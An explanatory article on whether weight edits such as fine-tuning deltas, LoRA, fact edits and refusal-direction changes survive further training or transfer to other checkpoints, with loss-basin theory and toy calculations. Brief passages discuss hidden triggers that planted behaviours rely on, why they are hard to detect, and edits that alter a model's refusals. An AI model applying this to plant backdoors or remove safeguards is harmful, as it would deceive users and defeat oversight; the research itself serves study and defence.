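# When changes to a model's weights survive later training or carry over to other checkpoints

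## Weight edits, and the difference between surviving and transferring

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly each unit of a neural network affects the units after it. Developers find the weights by training the model and can change them later, either by training it on new examples or by computing a change and applying it directly. Such a change may give the model a skill, replace a fact it recites or make it decline certain requests.

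After someone changes a model's weights, the developer usually trains the model further, customers adapt it, and a newer version comes out some months later. Anyone making such a change therefore needs to know whether the new behavior will survive more training, and whether the change itself, which is a long list of numbers, will work when added to another version of the model. A company that has trained a model to refuse harmful requests wants the refusals to last, and a team that doesn't want to repeat its fine-tuning for every release wants a change it can carry over. Both questions also apply to changes made to do harm.

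### How a model gets its weights

Training proceeds in small steps. At each step, the program makes predictions on a batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. It then uses the gradient, a list of the loss's slopes with respect to each weight, to move every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one point during training.

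The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for governments, describes the stages of training in order. In pretraining, the first stage, a model spends weeks or months learning from a vast and mixed collection of data, mostly by predicting the next piece of text. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but is not yet a good assistant. Continued pretraining trains such a checkpoint in the same way on further text, often newer or more specialized. Fine-tuning also starts from an existing checkpoint but uses a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers instead of copying finished ones. These are scored using human preferences or an automatic check, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

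Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an idea of how many checkpoints this leaves. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), then on 100 billion tokens selected for mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on another 50 or 100 billion, depending on model size, so that the model could handle long documents. From the resulting base model they made one version that writes out its reasoning, one that answers directly, and several that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. They also released the intermediate checkpoints. At each model size, all of these belong to one lineage, meaning that they descend from a single pretraining run. Repeating the stages after pretraining whenever the base model changes would take a fair amount of work.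 For the larger reasoning model, those stages took about nine of the project's 56 days on a cluster with 1,024 processors.

### The weight delta and task arithmetic

Suppose a team fine-tunes a checkpoint. Subtract the starting weights from the finished ones, number by number, and what remains is the weight delta. If a particular weight went from 0.50 to 0.53, its entry in the delta is +0.03. With θ standing for all the weights together:

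δ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(start)

Adding δ back to the starting checkpoint reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly, so we can learn something new only by using δ in other ways.

Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *Editing models with task arithmetic*, called the delta a task vector and added it to the starting weights, scaled by a factor λ, to get θ(start) + λδ. Adding the task vectors of several tasks to one starting checkpoint could improve the model on all of them at once. Using a negative λ, which they called negation, made the model do less of what the fine-tuning had taught. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a small model by present standards, on toxic internet comments and then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original weights. The share of generated texts that a classifier marked as toxic fell from 4.8 percent to 0.8 percent. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly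 a model predicts ordinary prose, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

Later work makes that result look less general. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) tried plain subtraction on a larger model, Llama-2-7B, and found that it could not reduce toxicity effectively without also hurting reasoning and general knowledge. The suggested explanation is that a toxicity vector shares components with the vectors for unrelated tasks, so subtracting it also removes some of those shared components.

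Task arithmetic also normally relies on a single starting checkpoint. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025) make this assumption explicit in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, and note that a task vector often fails when simply added to a model with different pretraining.

### The kinds of edit

Fine-tuning all the weights is one way to produce a delta. The resulting delta has an entry for every weight, so it is as big as the model. It can come from supervised examples or from reinforcement learning. *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) found that the delta from supervised fine-tuning was nearly orthogonal to the delta from the reinforcement learning that followed it.

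LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the delta small by design. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze an original weight matrix W and learn two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change, so the new matrix is W + BA. The rank, the number of columns in B and rows in A, limits how complicated the change can be. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size they cite for GPT-3, a full delta has about 151 million entries, while B and A at rank 4 have 98,304 in total. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. After training, one can merge BA into W, and subtract it later to recover the original weights. Applied at rank 4 to two of the matrices in each layer, LoRA cut the saved file for GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

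Researchers can edit a fact stored in a model directly, without fine-tuning. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced GPT-2 XL's recall of facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, to feedforward layers in the middle of the network, as the model processes the last token of the subject's name. Their method, ROME, treats one matrix in such a layer as a lookup table. It computes a key, the pattern of activity that "Space Needle" produces there, and searches for a value that would make the model answer "Paris". It then ties that key to that value with a rank-one change to the matrix, the simplest kind of change, while disturbing the table's other entries as little as possible. In a test on 10,000 facts, editing raised accuracy on the target statements from 22.2 percent to 99.8 percent. The test also included a rewording of each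 statement and an unrelated fact that should not have changed.

Researchers can also build a weight edit from activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes a prompt. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) wanted to curb false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless question such as how to kill a Python process. They compared average activations on different groups of prompts and took the difference as a direction associated with refusing. Removing a direction from the activations is equivalent to a fixed low-rank change in the weights, which can be saved and treated like any other delta. What such a direction represents depends a good deal on the prompts used to build it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) built a reference direction by contrasting harmful prompts that a model refused with benign ones that it answered.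 Directions built from the same contrast on other prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.90 to the reference, where 1 means identical. A direction built by contrasting refused and answered benign prompts had a similarity of only 0.21. The usual "refusal direction" therefore has more to do with distinguishing harmful prompts from benign ones than with refusal itself.

### Two orders of operation

Survival means making the edit first and training the model afterwards. The edit has survived if the edited behavior is still there at the end. Transfer means taking a delta made on one checkpoint, the source, adding it to another, the target, and finding the behavior there without any training. When the target descends from the source, the same ingredients go into both and only the order differs:

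```
Survival:  start → add the delta → train further → look for the behavior
Transfer:  start → train further → add the delta → look for the behavior
```

Ordinary addition gives the same sum in either order, and it is tempting to expect that here. But later training is not a fixed quantity. It computes each step from the weights it starts with, and an edit has changed those. Write u(θ) for the whole movement that later training produces when it begins at θ. The two routes then end at

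```
Edit, then train:  θ + δ + u(θ + δ)
Train, then add:   θ + u(θ) + δ
```

and the gap between them is u(θ + δ) − u(θ), which is the difference the edit makes to the later training. The gap vanishes only if that training would have moved the weights in the same way without the edit.

For a very short run, we can calculate the gap between editing before training and adding the stored delta afterwards. Suppose the edit is a single gradient step of size η on task A, and the later training is a single step of the same size on task B. Let g_A and g_B be the two gradients at the starting weights, and let H_B be the matrix of second derivatives of B's loss, which describes its curvature. Editing first moves the weights, which changes B's gradient from g_B to about g_B − ηH_B g_A. The final weights therefore differ by η²H_B g_A, to leading order, from those produced by training first and then adding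 the stored delta.

If the team repeats the step on A at the target instead of reusing the stored delta, the curvature of A's loss shifts the result by a similar term, η²H_A g_B. Together, the two terms give the difference between training on A then B and training on B then A, η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B), which *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) derives for any two gradient steps. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) reaches the same term but cautions that the derivation assumes each step depends only on the current gradient. An optimizer that carries information over from earlier steps can add an order effect proportional to η, which for small steps is much larger than one proportional to η². Fine-tuning runs also take thousands of steps, so the formula is better for explaining why order matters than for predicting how much it matters.

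*Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) compared adding an edit, in this case instruction-following, to Llama 3 before and after further training on new text. One model started from the instruction-tuned version and was trained further. The other started from the base version, was trained further, and then had the instruction delta added. Adding the delta at the end gave scores about 4 points higher on average after 500 million new tokens, and 5 points higher after a billion. Because these scores are averages over tasks, they don't show how much of the gap came from damage to instruction-following and how much from poorer learning of the new text.

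Many different settings of the weights give nearly the same outputs. If both routes end in the same basin, a region of weight space where the behavior hardly changes, the difference between their weights does no harm. Some transfers also have no matching survival test. The target may be an older checkpoint than the source, a case that Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) call backporting in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*. The target may also come from a separate pretraining run, in which case further training can't lead from the source to the target.

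### The share of gain recovered

Judging a transfer takes three scores on the target: its score before the delta, its score with the delta, and its score after somebody fine-tunes it directly. The share of gain recovered is

(score with delta − score before) ÷ (score after direct fine-tuning − score before)

In an invented example, a new release of a model scores 40 on a mathematics test, and fine-tuning it directly raises the score to 70. Adding the delta from the previous release instead, with no training, raises it to 61. The delta has recovered 21 of the 30 points, a share of 0.7. If the score had dropped to 37, the share would be −0.1, meaning the delta had made the model worse at the test. The share can also exceed 1, because direct fine-tuning doesn't set an upper limit on the score. For example, the team may have had better training examples when it made the old delta.

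The ratio becomes unstable when direct fine-tuning adds little. In Lin and colleagues' scores for Llama 3.1 8B, the instruction-tuned version beats the base model by 44.1 points on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but by only 6.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. If a model with a transferred delta scores three points below the instruction-tuned version, it has lost 7 percent of the gain on IFEval but about half of it on MMLU.

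### What counts as "still there"

*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) and *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) check whether an edited fact survives by asking the model for it before and after the later training. This check is simple, but other behaviors need more careful testing.

A benchmark score is an average over many questions, some of which the model could already answer before the edit. An unchanged average can hide losses on some questions and gains on others, so *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) measures the two separately. Gains are also ambiguous, because an instruction-tuned model may do better than its base model only because a plain question now brings out knowledge the base model already had. A survival test on a benchmark therefore needs a control, which is the same starting checkpoint put through the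 same further training without the edit. Without this control, we can't tell whether a good score comes from the edit or from the further training.

Refusals are hard to count accurately. A common shortcut is to search each response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Wang and colleagues used this method for most of their experiments, but hand checks showed that its results differed slightly from human judgment on harmful prompts, so they used a classifier for the main results. Their edited version of Llama-2-7B-chat complied with 3.1 percent of harmful prompts according to the phrase search and 5.4 percent according to the classifier. A response can also appear to comply without doing what the prompt asked. In one of their examples, a model asked for an article blaming 5G for COVID-19 wrote one debunking the idea. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful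 prompts, so researchers also have to report the refusal rate on harmless ones.

A hidden trigger is an input, perhaps an odd phrase, that sets off a behavior the model otherwise never shows. Benchmark scores and refusal rates can be the same whether or not the trigger still works, so a test has to compare the model's responses to the same prompt with and without the phrase. This is easy for researchers who planted the trigger themselves, but someone who doesn't know the phrase can run any number of ordinary prompts, see nothing unusual, and learn very little about whether the trigger survived.

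## Loss basins and straight-line connectivity

It matters little whether an edit comes before or after further training if both orders produce models in the same basin. Nobody can map a whole basin, because the weights of a model with billions of parameters can change in billions of directions. Researchers usually take two trained models, mix their weights in various proportions, and measure the loss of each mixture. The mixtures all lie on the straight line between the two models. This test is relevant to edits because adding a weight delta, whole or scaled down, also moves a checkpoint along a straight line.

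### The loss barrier

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be two sets of weights for the same kind of network, and let α be the share taken from θ₂. With L for the loss, the loss barrier is

```
max over α from 0 to 1 of L((1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂)  −  ½ (L(θ₁) + L(θ₂))
```

The barrier is the highest loss among the mixtures minus the average loss of the two models being mixed. When it is near zero, the models are linearly connected. The definition goes back to *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), in which Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues used the error rate instead of the loss and treated anything below 2 percentage points as zero. *Model Merging* (2026), a text on combining models through their weights, still uses the barrier as its key measure of linear connectivity.

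A network with two weights, a and b, gives a small example. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, and it should return the input unchanged. Its loss is (ab − 1)², which is zero whenever ab = 1, as it is at (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2). The midpoint between those two is (1.25, 1.25), where the product is 1.5625 and the loss is 0.5625², or about 0.32. That is the highest loss on the straight line between them, so the barrier is about 0.32, even though the two networks compute the same function. The barrier between (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10), which also compute that function, is about 600. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) derives cases in which the barrier between two perfect solutions has no upper limit.

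A curve can avoid the barrier. If we lower a gradually from 2 to 0.5 and keep b equal to 1/a, the loss stays at zero. In 2018, two research groups found low-loss curves between image classifiers that had started from different random weights. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) found them between image generators, and between models that match pictures with captions. Their method moves a few layers a short way toward the other model, retrains until the loss is low again, and repeats. Every stretch of such a curve requires training, so we learn little from it about whether someone can add a stored delta in one straight move. A low-loss curve also doesn't always exist. To get from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) in the two-weight network, a has to pass through zero, where the loss is 1.

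### Runs that share a start

Networks usually train on examples in a random order, and Frankle and colleagues tested how much this randomness affects where training ends. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and trained each copy to the end with its own random order. Then they measured the barrier between the finished copies, and repeated the experiment with increasing k until the barrier vanished.

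With k = 0 the copies shared only their random starting weights, and mixing them usually gave a network no better than guessing, though a small network for reading handwritten digits was an exception. For networks trained on small photographs, the barrier vanished once the copies shared their first 2,000 steps for ResNet-20 (3 percent of training) and 1,000 steps for VGG-16 (1.5 percent). On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the copies had to share the first 20 percent of training for ResNet-50 and 16 percent for Inception-v3. A late split also leaves the copies less time to drift apart, but that does not seem to explain the result, because the barriers were the same when copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were given a full-length run after the split.

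In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) studied models that shared all of pretraining, fine-tuning ImageNet classifiers on other photographs, clip art, quick sketches and chest X-rays. Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights had no barrier between them. Two models trained from random weights had a clear barrier, even when both started from the same random weights. Distance explains only part of this difference. On photographs, the fine-tuned pair ended 193 units apart and the pair trained from scratch ended 815 units apart. But on chest X-rays the distances were 200 and 255, and still only the pair trained from scratch had a barrier.

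Neyshabur and colleagues also formally defined a "basin" as a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The loss is nearly constant inside the basin and higher just outside. They looked for its edge by extending the line beyond the two fine-tuned models. In the basin they found for photographs, the test error averaged 21.1 percent, with an average deviation of less than 0.4 percentage points.

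Both experiments are several years old and used only image classifiers, but many people drew from them the general rule that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint share a basin. Some later work supports this rule. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a thesis that reprints a 2022 paper on small networks, split training into many branches instead of two. After a late enough split, nearly every random mixture of the branches had a lower loss than the nearest branch, so the low-loss region extends well beyond single lines. The local curvature of the loss did not change noticeably at the step where this became possible, so measuring curvature at one checkpoint would not have shown whether runs starting there would end up linearly connected.

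Other work has found that the rule doesn't always hold. Whether it does depends on how long the models train separately, and the rule has failed for some text classifiers even after ordinary fine-tuning.

### How far fine-tuning moves a language model

Post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a base model into an assistant, changes nearly all of a language model's weights by a modest amount. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* compared versions of models from four families: Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. Post-training had changed all 291 to 339 arrays of weights in a model. Yet corresponding blocks of weights had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, and the change was less than 13 percent of the size of the original weights. These two figures are roughly equivalent, although the cosine makes the change look smaller. Two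 sets of weights of equal overall size with a cosine of 0.99 differ by √(2 × 0.01), or about 14 percent of that size.

Even a modest change could cross a barrier. Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Task Vector Descent* by fine-tuning SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small chat model, on worked mathematics problems. They mixed each of 15 checkpoints with the starting model in four proportions. The last checkpoint came after 20,000 steps of 16 examples each. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, changed smoothly along the line from the starting model to each checkpoint, with no pronounced dip. Four mixtures per line could miss a narrow dip, but probably not a broad one.

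By contrast, mixing the weights of Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model with about 5.5 trillion tokens of its own pretraining, sharply reduced performance. At the 7-billion-parameter size, Qwen2.5 solved 63.4 percent of a set of programming problems and Coder solved 68.8 percent, but a mixture of 60 percent Qwen2.5 and 40 percent Coder solved 18.2 percent. The average score on four general tests was 68.8 percent for Qwen2.5, 65.1 percent for Coder and 43.8 percent for the mixture. Baumann and colleagues found the same pattern in the 1.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions.

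*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* also reports Qwen2.5-Coder as an exception, with a cosine similarity to the general model of only about 0.64. It treats Coder as independently trained, whereas Baumann and colleagues call it a descendant of Qwen2.5. The 0.64 similarity suggests descent, because two unrelated lists of many thousands of weights would normally have a cosine near zero. If Coder is a descendant, then two checkpoints from one lineage can stop being linearly connected once enough training separates them. These two experiments don't show how much training that takes, because the amounts they cover are too far apart to locate the point at which a barrier appears.

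### How wide a language model's basin is

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, measured basins around a single model. They chose a random direction by drawing a number for each weight from a normal distribution, then tested the model as they moved its weights further in that direction. The tests covered general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and refusal of harmful requests (AdvBench). In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, scores stayed almost constant up to a certain distance and then collapsed. Different random directions gave nearly the same curve. In a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, scores changed gradually instead.

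The basin's width depends on the task. In Llama and Qwen, programming collapsed at a smaller scale than general knowledge. Refusal collapsed at about the same scale as general knowledge in those two models, but at a smaller scale in Mistral. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining creates a wide basin for general ability, and later stages of training create basins for particular skills, which are often narrower and vary with the model and the training settings.

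The flat floor of the basin also depends on how the tests are scored. Each answer counts as right or wrong, so a model can become less sure of a right answer without losing points, until a wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one. With tests based on the probabilities that the model assigns, the flat floor disappeared and performance changed smoothly. Chen and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong scoring is not the whole explanation, because models inside the basin often reworded their solutions and still reached the correct answer. However, they measured a region of constant test scores, and the loss may well be rising within it.

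Random noise is also a mild test of how much weight change a model can tolerate. When Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction, a tiny step along it destroyed every ability they measured. Fine-tuning directions fall somewhere between the two. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction toward the official long-context version behaved much like random noise, but the flat region was narrower along the direction produced by fine-tuning on instructions unlike the original training data.

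Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical guarantee that holds for any change to the weights, however badly chosen. Suppose a model scores p on average when noise of scale σ disturbs its weights. After a delta of length ‖δ‖, its average score under the same noise is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, they establish p ≥ 0.9 at σ = 0.003. With those values, the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 once the delta reaches a length of about 0.004. Noise of the same scale on 7 billion weights has a length of about 250. The model thus withstands random changes some 65,000 times longer than the changes for which the formula guarantees even half marks. A single optimizer step can exceed 0.004, so the guarantee is of little use for real fine-tuning.

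Their training experiment is better evidence that basin width matters for survival. They pretrained a 127-million-parameter GPT-2 while adding random noise to its weights at each step, which widened its basin. After instruction fine-tuning, it lost less of its earlier ability than versions pretrained with an ordinary optimizer or with two other methods meant to flatten the loss. But the model is very small, and the lost abilities came from pretraining, not from a later edit.

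### Text classifiers that learned different rules

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found exceptions to the rule about shared starts. They studied copies of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and were trained on the same examples. They differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting values of a small final layer.

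All the copies did about equally well on ordinary test questions. But *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), the source of these models, had already found large differences on questions designed to expose a shortcut. The shortcut is to assume that the second sentence follows from the first whenever the first contains all its words. A model using it would accept that "The lawyer paid the doctor" follows from "The doctor paid the lawyer". On questions like this one, accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 percent.

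Juneja and colleagues took the five best and five worst copies on these questions and mixed them in pairs. Good copies connected well with each other, as did bad ones. A barrier in the loss on ordinary test questions separated good copies from bad ones, although the two had seemed equivalent on those questions. The researchers then sorted a larger set of copies into groups using the convexity gap, the largest barrier on any part of the line between two models. Group membership predicted accuracy on the shortcut questions much better than the sharpness of the loss around each copy did. Models trained to recognize paraphrases and to judge grammar also fell into groups that generalized differently.

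With more training, some of the paraphrase models that relied on shortcuts drifted from near the edge of their group toward the better group, but those in the middle became more firmly separated from it. So a model can enter a basin early in fine-tuning and stay there.

A shared pretrained start doesn't guarantee a shared basin, but we can't conclude from this result that chat models fine-tuned from one checkpoint will split into groups in the same way. The copies had different starting weights in their randomly initialized final layers, and fine-tuning a present-day chat model usually adds no such layer. Plain distance between the weights also behaved much like the convexity gap, so it is unclear how much the barrier adds beyond distance.

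### What a barrier measures

Linearly connected models can behave less alike than the BERT groups suggest. In small image classifiers, Yunis measured the share of training images that every branch in a connected region classified correctly. This share was well below the accuracy of a typical branch, and the share common to several separate regions was lower still. The 2022 paper concluded that the ability to mix models is "only loosely related to functional similarity".

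The count is a strict test, however. If ten models are each right on 90 percent of the images and make their mistakes independently, all ten are right on only 35 percent. An image common to all regions must also be common to each one, so the count across regions could not have been higher than the count within any single region. The experiment shows that linearly connected models can make different mistakes, but it probably overstates how different they are. Neyshabur and colleagues had compared models in pairs and found that two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights made more similar mistakes than two trained from scratch.

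A large barrier doesn't imply different behavior either. The two-weight networks above compute the same function even though the barrier between them is 600. In a real network, reordering the hidden units along with their connections also leaves the function unchanged while moving the weights a long way.

The barrier also describes only the worst point on the line. In *BUMP* (short for "Brief Unexpected Mid-Interpolation Peak"), Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) looked for the best point. They trained image classifiers separately and reordered the units of one to match the other (permutation alignment) before mixing them. Test accuracy rose slightly near each end of the line, rather than in the middle as the name suggests, with about a tenth of the other model mixed in. It then dropped toward the midpoint, so a small share of another model can help even where an equal mixture does harm.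 For the widest networks in their main comparison, the average gain at a fixed proportion was 0.18 percentage points. Moving the same distance toward random weights gave no gain, so the improvement depended on the other model having learned something.

A barrier near zero shows that mixtures of two particular models keep a low loss on a particular set of data. The choice of data matters when studying an edit, because one edited fact contributes almost nothing to the average loss over ordinary text. The loss can stay nearly flat along the line between the models while the fact disappears partway along it. Testing the mixtures on the edited behavior would reveal this. A flat loss along the line also does not guarantee a low loss for weights off the line, and adding a delta to a different checkpoint usually produces such weights.

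## Does a shared basin make a delta portable? The argument step by step

A delta often works on a checkpoint other than the one it was made on, and a common explanation is that the two checkpoints share a basin. Lin and colleagues, for example, conclude that transfer works best when source and target are linearly connected. They moved deltas between checkpoints of one model, OLMo 2, and compared accuracies, but they reported no loss barriers. Their explanation therefore relies on an argument, which has three premises:

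1. Checkpoints of one lineage are linearly connected.
2. Within a connected region, a delta has nearly the same effect wherever someone adds it.
3. If a delta has the same effect on the loss, it produces the same behavior.

Connectivity within a lineage is common and easy to check. But it doesn't imply that a delta has the same effect throughout the connected region, and assuming that it does is the weakest step in the argument.

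### Connectivity within a lineage

Most of the evidence on connectivity comes from fine-tuned models, but Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, measured barriers during pretraining. They pretrained language models of 60, 130 and 350 million parameters in six ways, one ordinary and five designed to save memory. They mixed each checkpoint with the next, for example the one after 1,000 steps with the one after 2,000. With every method, the barrier between neighboring checkpoints shrank as training went on. Between models pretrained by different methods, the barriers grew during training and were roughly 2 to 8, which is very high given that the ordinary 350-million-parameter model finished with a loss of about 3.

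These models are small, with one run for each method and size, and neighboring checkpoints are the easiest case. Connectivity between neighbors also doesn't imply connectivity between distant checkpoints. In the two-weight network of the previous section, the barrier between (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) is about 600. But if we go from one to the other in 49 short steps, keeping the product of the weights at 1 at each checkpoint, the barrier for each step is only about 0.000005.

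The premise could still hold if real training curves less than this. The chat model that Baumann and colleagues fine-tuned showed no pronounced dip, but their mixtures of Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder performed badly. Measuring a barrier takes a few evaluations and no training, so testing the two checkpoints directly is better than inferring connectivity from their lineage.

### The point that connectivity leaves untested

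Suppose the source and target are connected, and let d be the difference between their weights, so that θ(target) = θ(source) + d. The source, the target, the source plus the delta, and the target plus the delta form the corners of a parallelogram. A connectivity test covers the side between source and target, and whoever made the delta has tested the source plus the delta. Transfer depends on the fourth corner, the target plus the delta, which neither test covers.

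The two-weight network shows what can go wrong there. Its weights are u and v, and with an input of 1 it outputs uv. The source is (1, 1) and the target is (2, 0.5), so both output 1. Their midpoint, (1.5, 0.75), outputs 1.125. If the loss is (uv − 1)², the barrier is only about 0.016. Adding the delta (0, 1) moves the source to (1, 2), which outputs 2, and the target to (2, 1.5), which outputs 3. The same delta raises the output by 1 at the source and by 2 at the target, because adding 1 to v adds u to the output, and u is twice as large at the target.

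Moving the target closer to the source reduces both the barrier and the error, but at very different rates:

| Target | Barrier to the source | Rise in output from adding (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the source itself | 0 | 1 |
| (1.1, 0.91) | 0.000005 | 1.1 |
| (1.5, 0.67) | 0.0017 | 1.5 |
| (2, 0.5) | 0.016 | 2 |
| (10, 0.1) | 4.1 | 10 |

At (1.1, 0.91), the barrier is too small for almost any experiment to detect, but the delta's effect is 10 percent too large. For nearby targets in this example, the error grows in proportion to the distance, while the barrier grows with the fourth power of the distance.

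A basin is a whole region, so the target plus the delta may also lie inside it. If it does, the model should keep its general abilities, but that doesn't show that the edit works. Only the average loss on ordinary text stays nearly constant throughout the basin. The particular outputs a delta is meant to change can still vary, and if they couldn't, the delta would do nothing even at the source.

A barrier test between the target and the *edited* source comes closer. The midpoint of that line is the source plus half of the change from later training and half of the delta, so it lies halfway between the source and the fourth corner. The target and the edited source were trained separately from the same start, and Juneja and colleagues found barriers between text classifiers trained this way. Two base checkpoints could therefore be connected and still fail this stricter test.

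### The condition on the Jacobian

We can work out what transfer requires by expanding the output around each checkpoint. Let f be the model's output for some input. Its Jacobian J is a table of slopes that shows how the output responds to a small change in each weight, and H contains the second derivatives, which show how those slopes themselves change. Using s for the source and t for the target, the effects of adding δ are

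```
at the source:  f(θs + δ) − f(θs)  =  Js δ + ½ δᵀHs δ + …
at the target:  f(θt + δ) − f(θt)  =  Jt δ + ½ δᵀHt δ + …

mismatch                           =  (Jt − Js) δ + ½ δᵀ(Ht − Hs) δ + …
```

A delta therefore transfers well if the two checkpoints' Jacobians give nearly the same result when applied to *that delta* and the second-order terms are small or similar. The Jacobians can differ a lot in other directions without harming the transfer.

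The Jacobians differ because of the movement d from source to target, and to leading order (Jt − Js)δ is dᵀHδ. The output at the midpoint between source and target differs from the average of their outputs by about −⅛ dᵀHd, which doesn't depend on the edit δ. A connectivity test therefore measures curvature along the direction of later training, whereas transfer depends on the interaction between that training and the edit.

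In the example, the Jacobian is (v, u), which is (1, 1) at the source and (0.5, 2) at the target. Applying the difference, (−0.5, 1), to the delta (0, 1) gives 1, which is the whole mismatch. With the same checkpoints and barrier, applying it to the delta (1, 0.5) gives 0, and that delta transfers perfectly. The source becomes (2, 1.5), the target becomes (3, 1), and both output 3.

We can repair the delta that failed by adding only half of it, which moves the target to (2, 1) and gives the intended output of 2. We can also translate the delta. The target is the source with u doubled and v halved, and doing the same to (0, 1) gives (0, 0.5). Both repairs give the same result here, but translation works for every delta on this pair of checkpoints, and halving does not. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) applies a related idea to real networks.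 Its method aligns the internal activations of two models with a rotation, then adjusts the delta for the second model to preserve its effect on those activations.

### Arguments from the size of the weights

Lin and colleagues argue for portability by hypothesizing that fine-tuning the target would produce nearly the same delta as fine-tuning the source. If so, the transferred delta would work, but the two deltas don't have to be similar for transfer to succeed, because quite different weights can give the same behavior.

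Khan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PORTLLM*, try to show something similar for LoRA. They fine-tuned an original model and an updated version of it on the same tasks, then compared the two LoRA changes. Across four tasks, the updated model's weights plus the original model's LoRA change were on average 136 times as large as the difference between the two changes, so they call the difference negligible. But any LoRA change is tiny next to the full weights. Even two unrelated changes of equal size, which would differ by about 1.4 times the size of either one, would pass this test. The informative test would be to compare the difference with the size of the changes themselves.

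Their accuracy results are better evidence. Across seven tasks on Mistral-7B, the old change produced 0.87 to 1.32 times the gain from direct fine-tuning. But the update separating the two versions was itself a LoRA change, so the versions may have been close together.

The target's gradients are a better guide than the size of the weights. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, write the loss change from altering a delta as the gradient times the alteration, summed along the path between the two sets of weights. For a transfer, the same identity reads

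```
L(θt + δ) − L(θt)  =  ∫ ∇L(θt + sδ) · δ ds,   with s running from 0 to 1
```

The path here runs from the target to the target plus the delta, so every gradient in the formula is evaluated around the target, not around the source.

Tang and colleagues also tested which features of a delta matter, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They multiplied the delta's negative entries by one factor and its positive entries by another. Accuracy on school mathematics problems stayed between 74 and 76 percent, about the same as when they chose the entries at random. When they instead grouped the entries by the sign of the product of each entry and its gradient, and applied the two factors to those groups, accuracy fell to almost zero in five of six settings. Accuracy evidently depended on how the entries combined with the gradients, not on the signs of the entries alone, and the gradients can differ at another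 checkpoint.

Rinaldi and colleagues use this dependence to improve transfer between separately pretrained models. They filter the source model's delta using the signs of the target model's gradient, and they can estimate those signs from a handful of examples.

### When deltas act linearly

If a network's outputs were linear in its weights, the Jacobian would be the same everywhere and any delta would transfer exactly. Researchers once suspected that task arithmetic works because fine-tuning moves a model so little that it behaves this way. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested the idea on CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with captions, using eight image classification tasks. They replaced each network with its linear approximation around the pretrained weights θ₀:

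f_lin(θ) = f(θ₀) + J(θ₀)(θ − θ₀)

This replacement made the fine-tuned models much less accurate, so fine-tuning had not stayed within the linear range. Adding deltas still worked in the real network. In the smallest model, adding the deltas of all eight tasks raised average accuracy from 48.4 to 71.4 percent in the real network, but only to 57.1 percent in the linear approximation.

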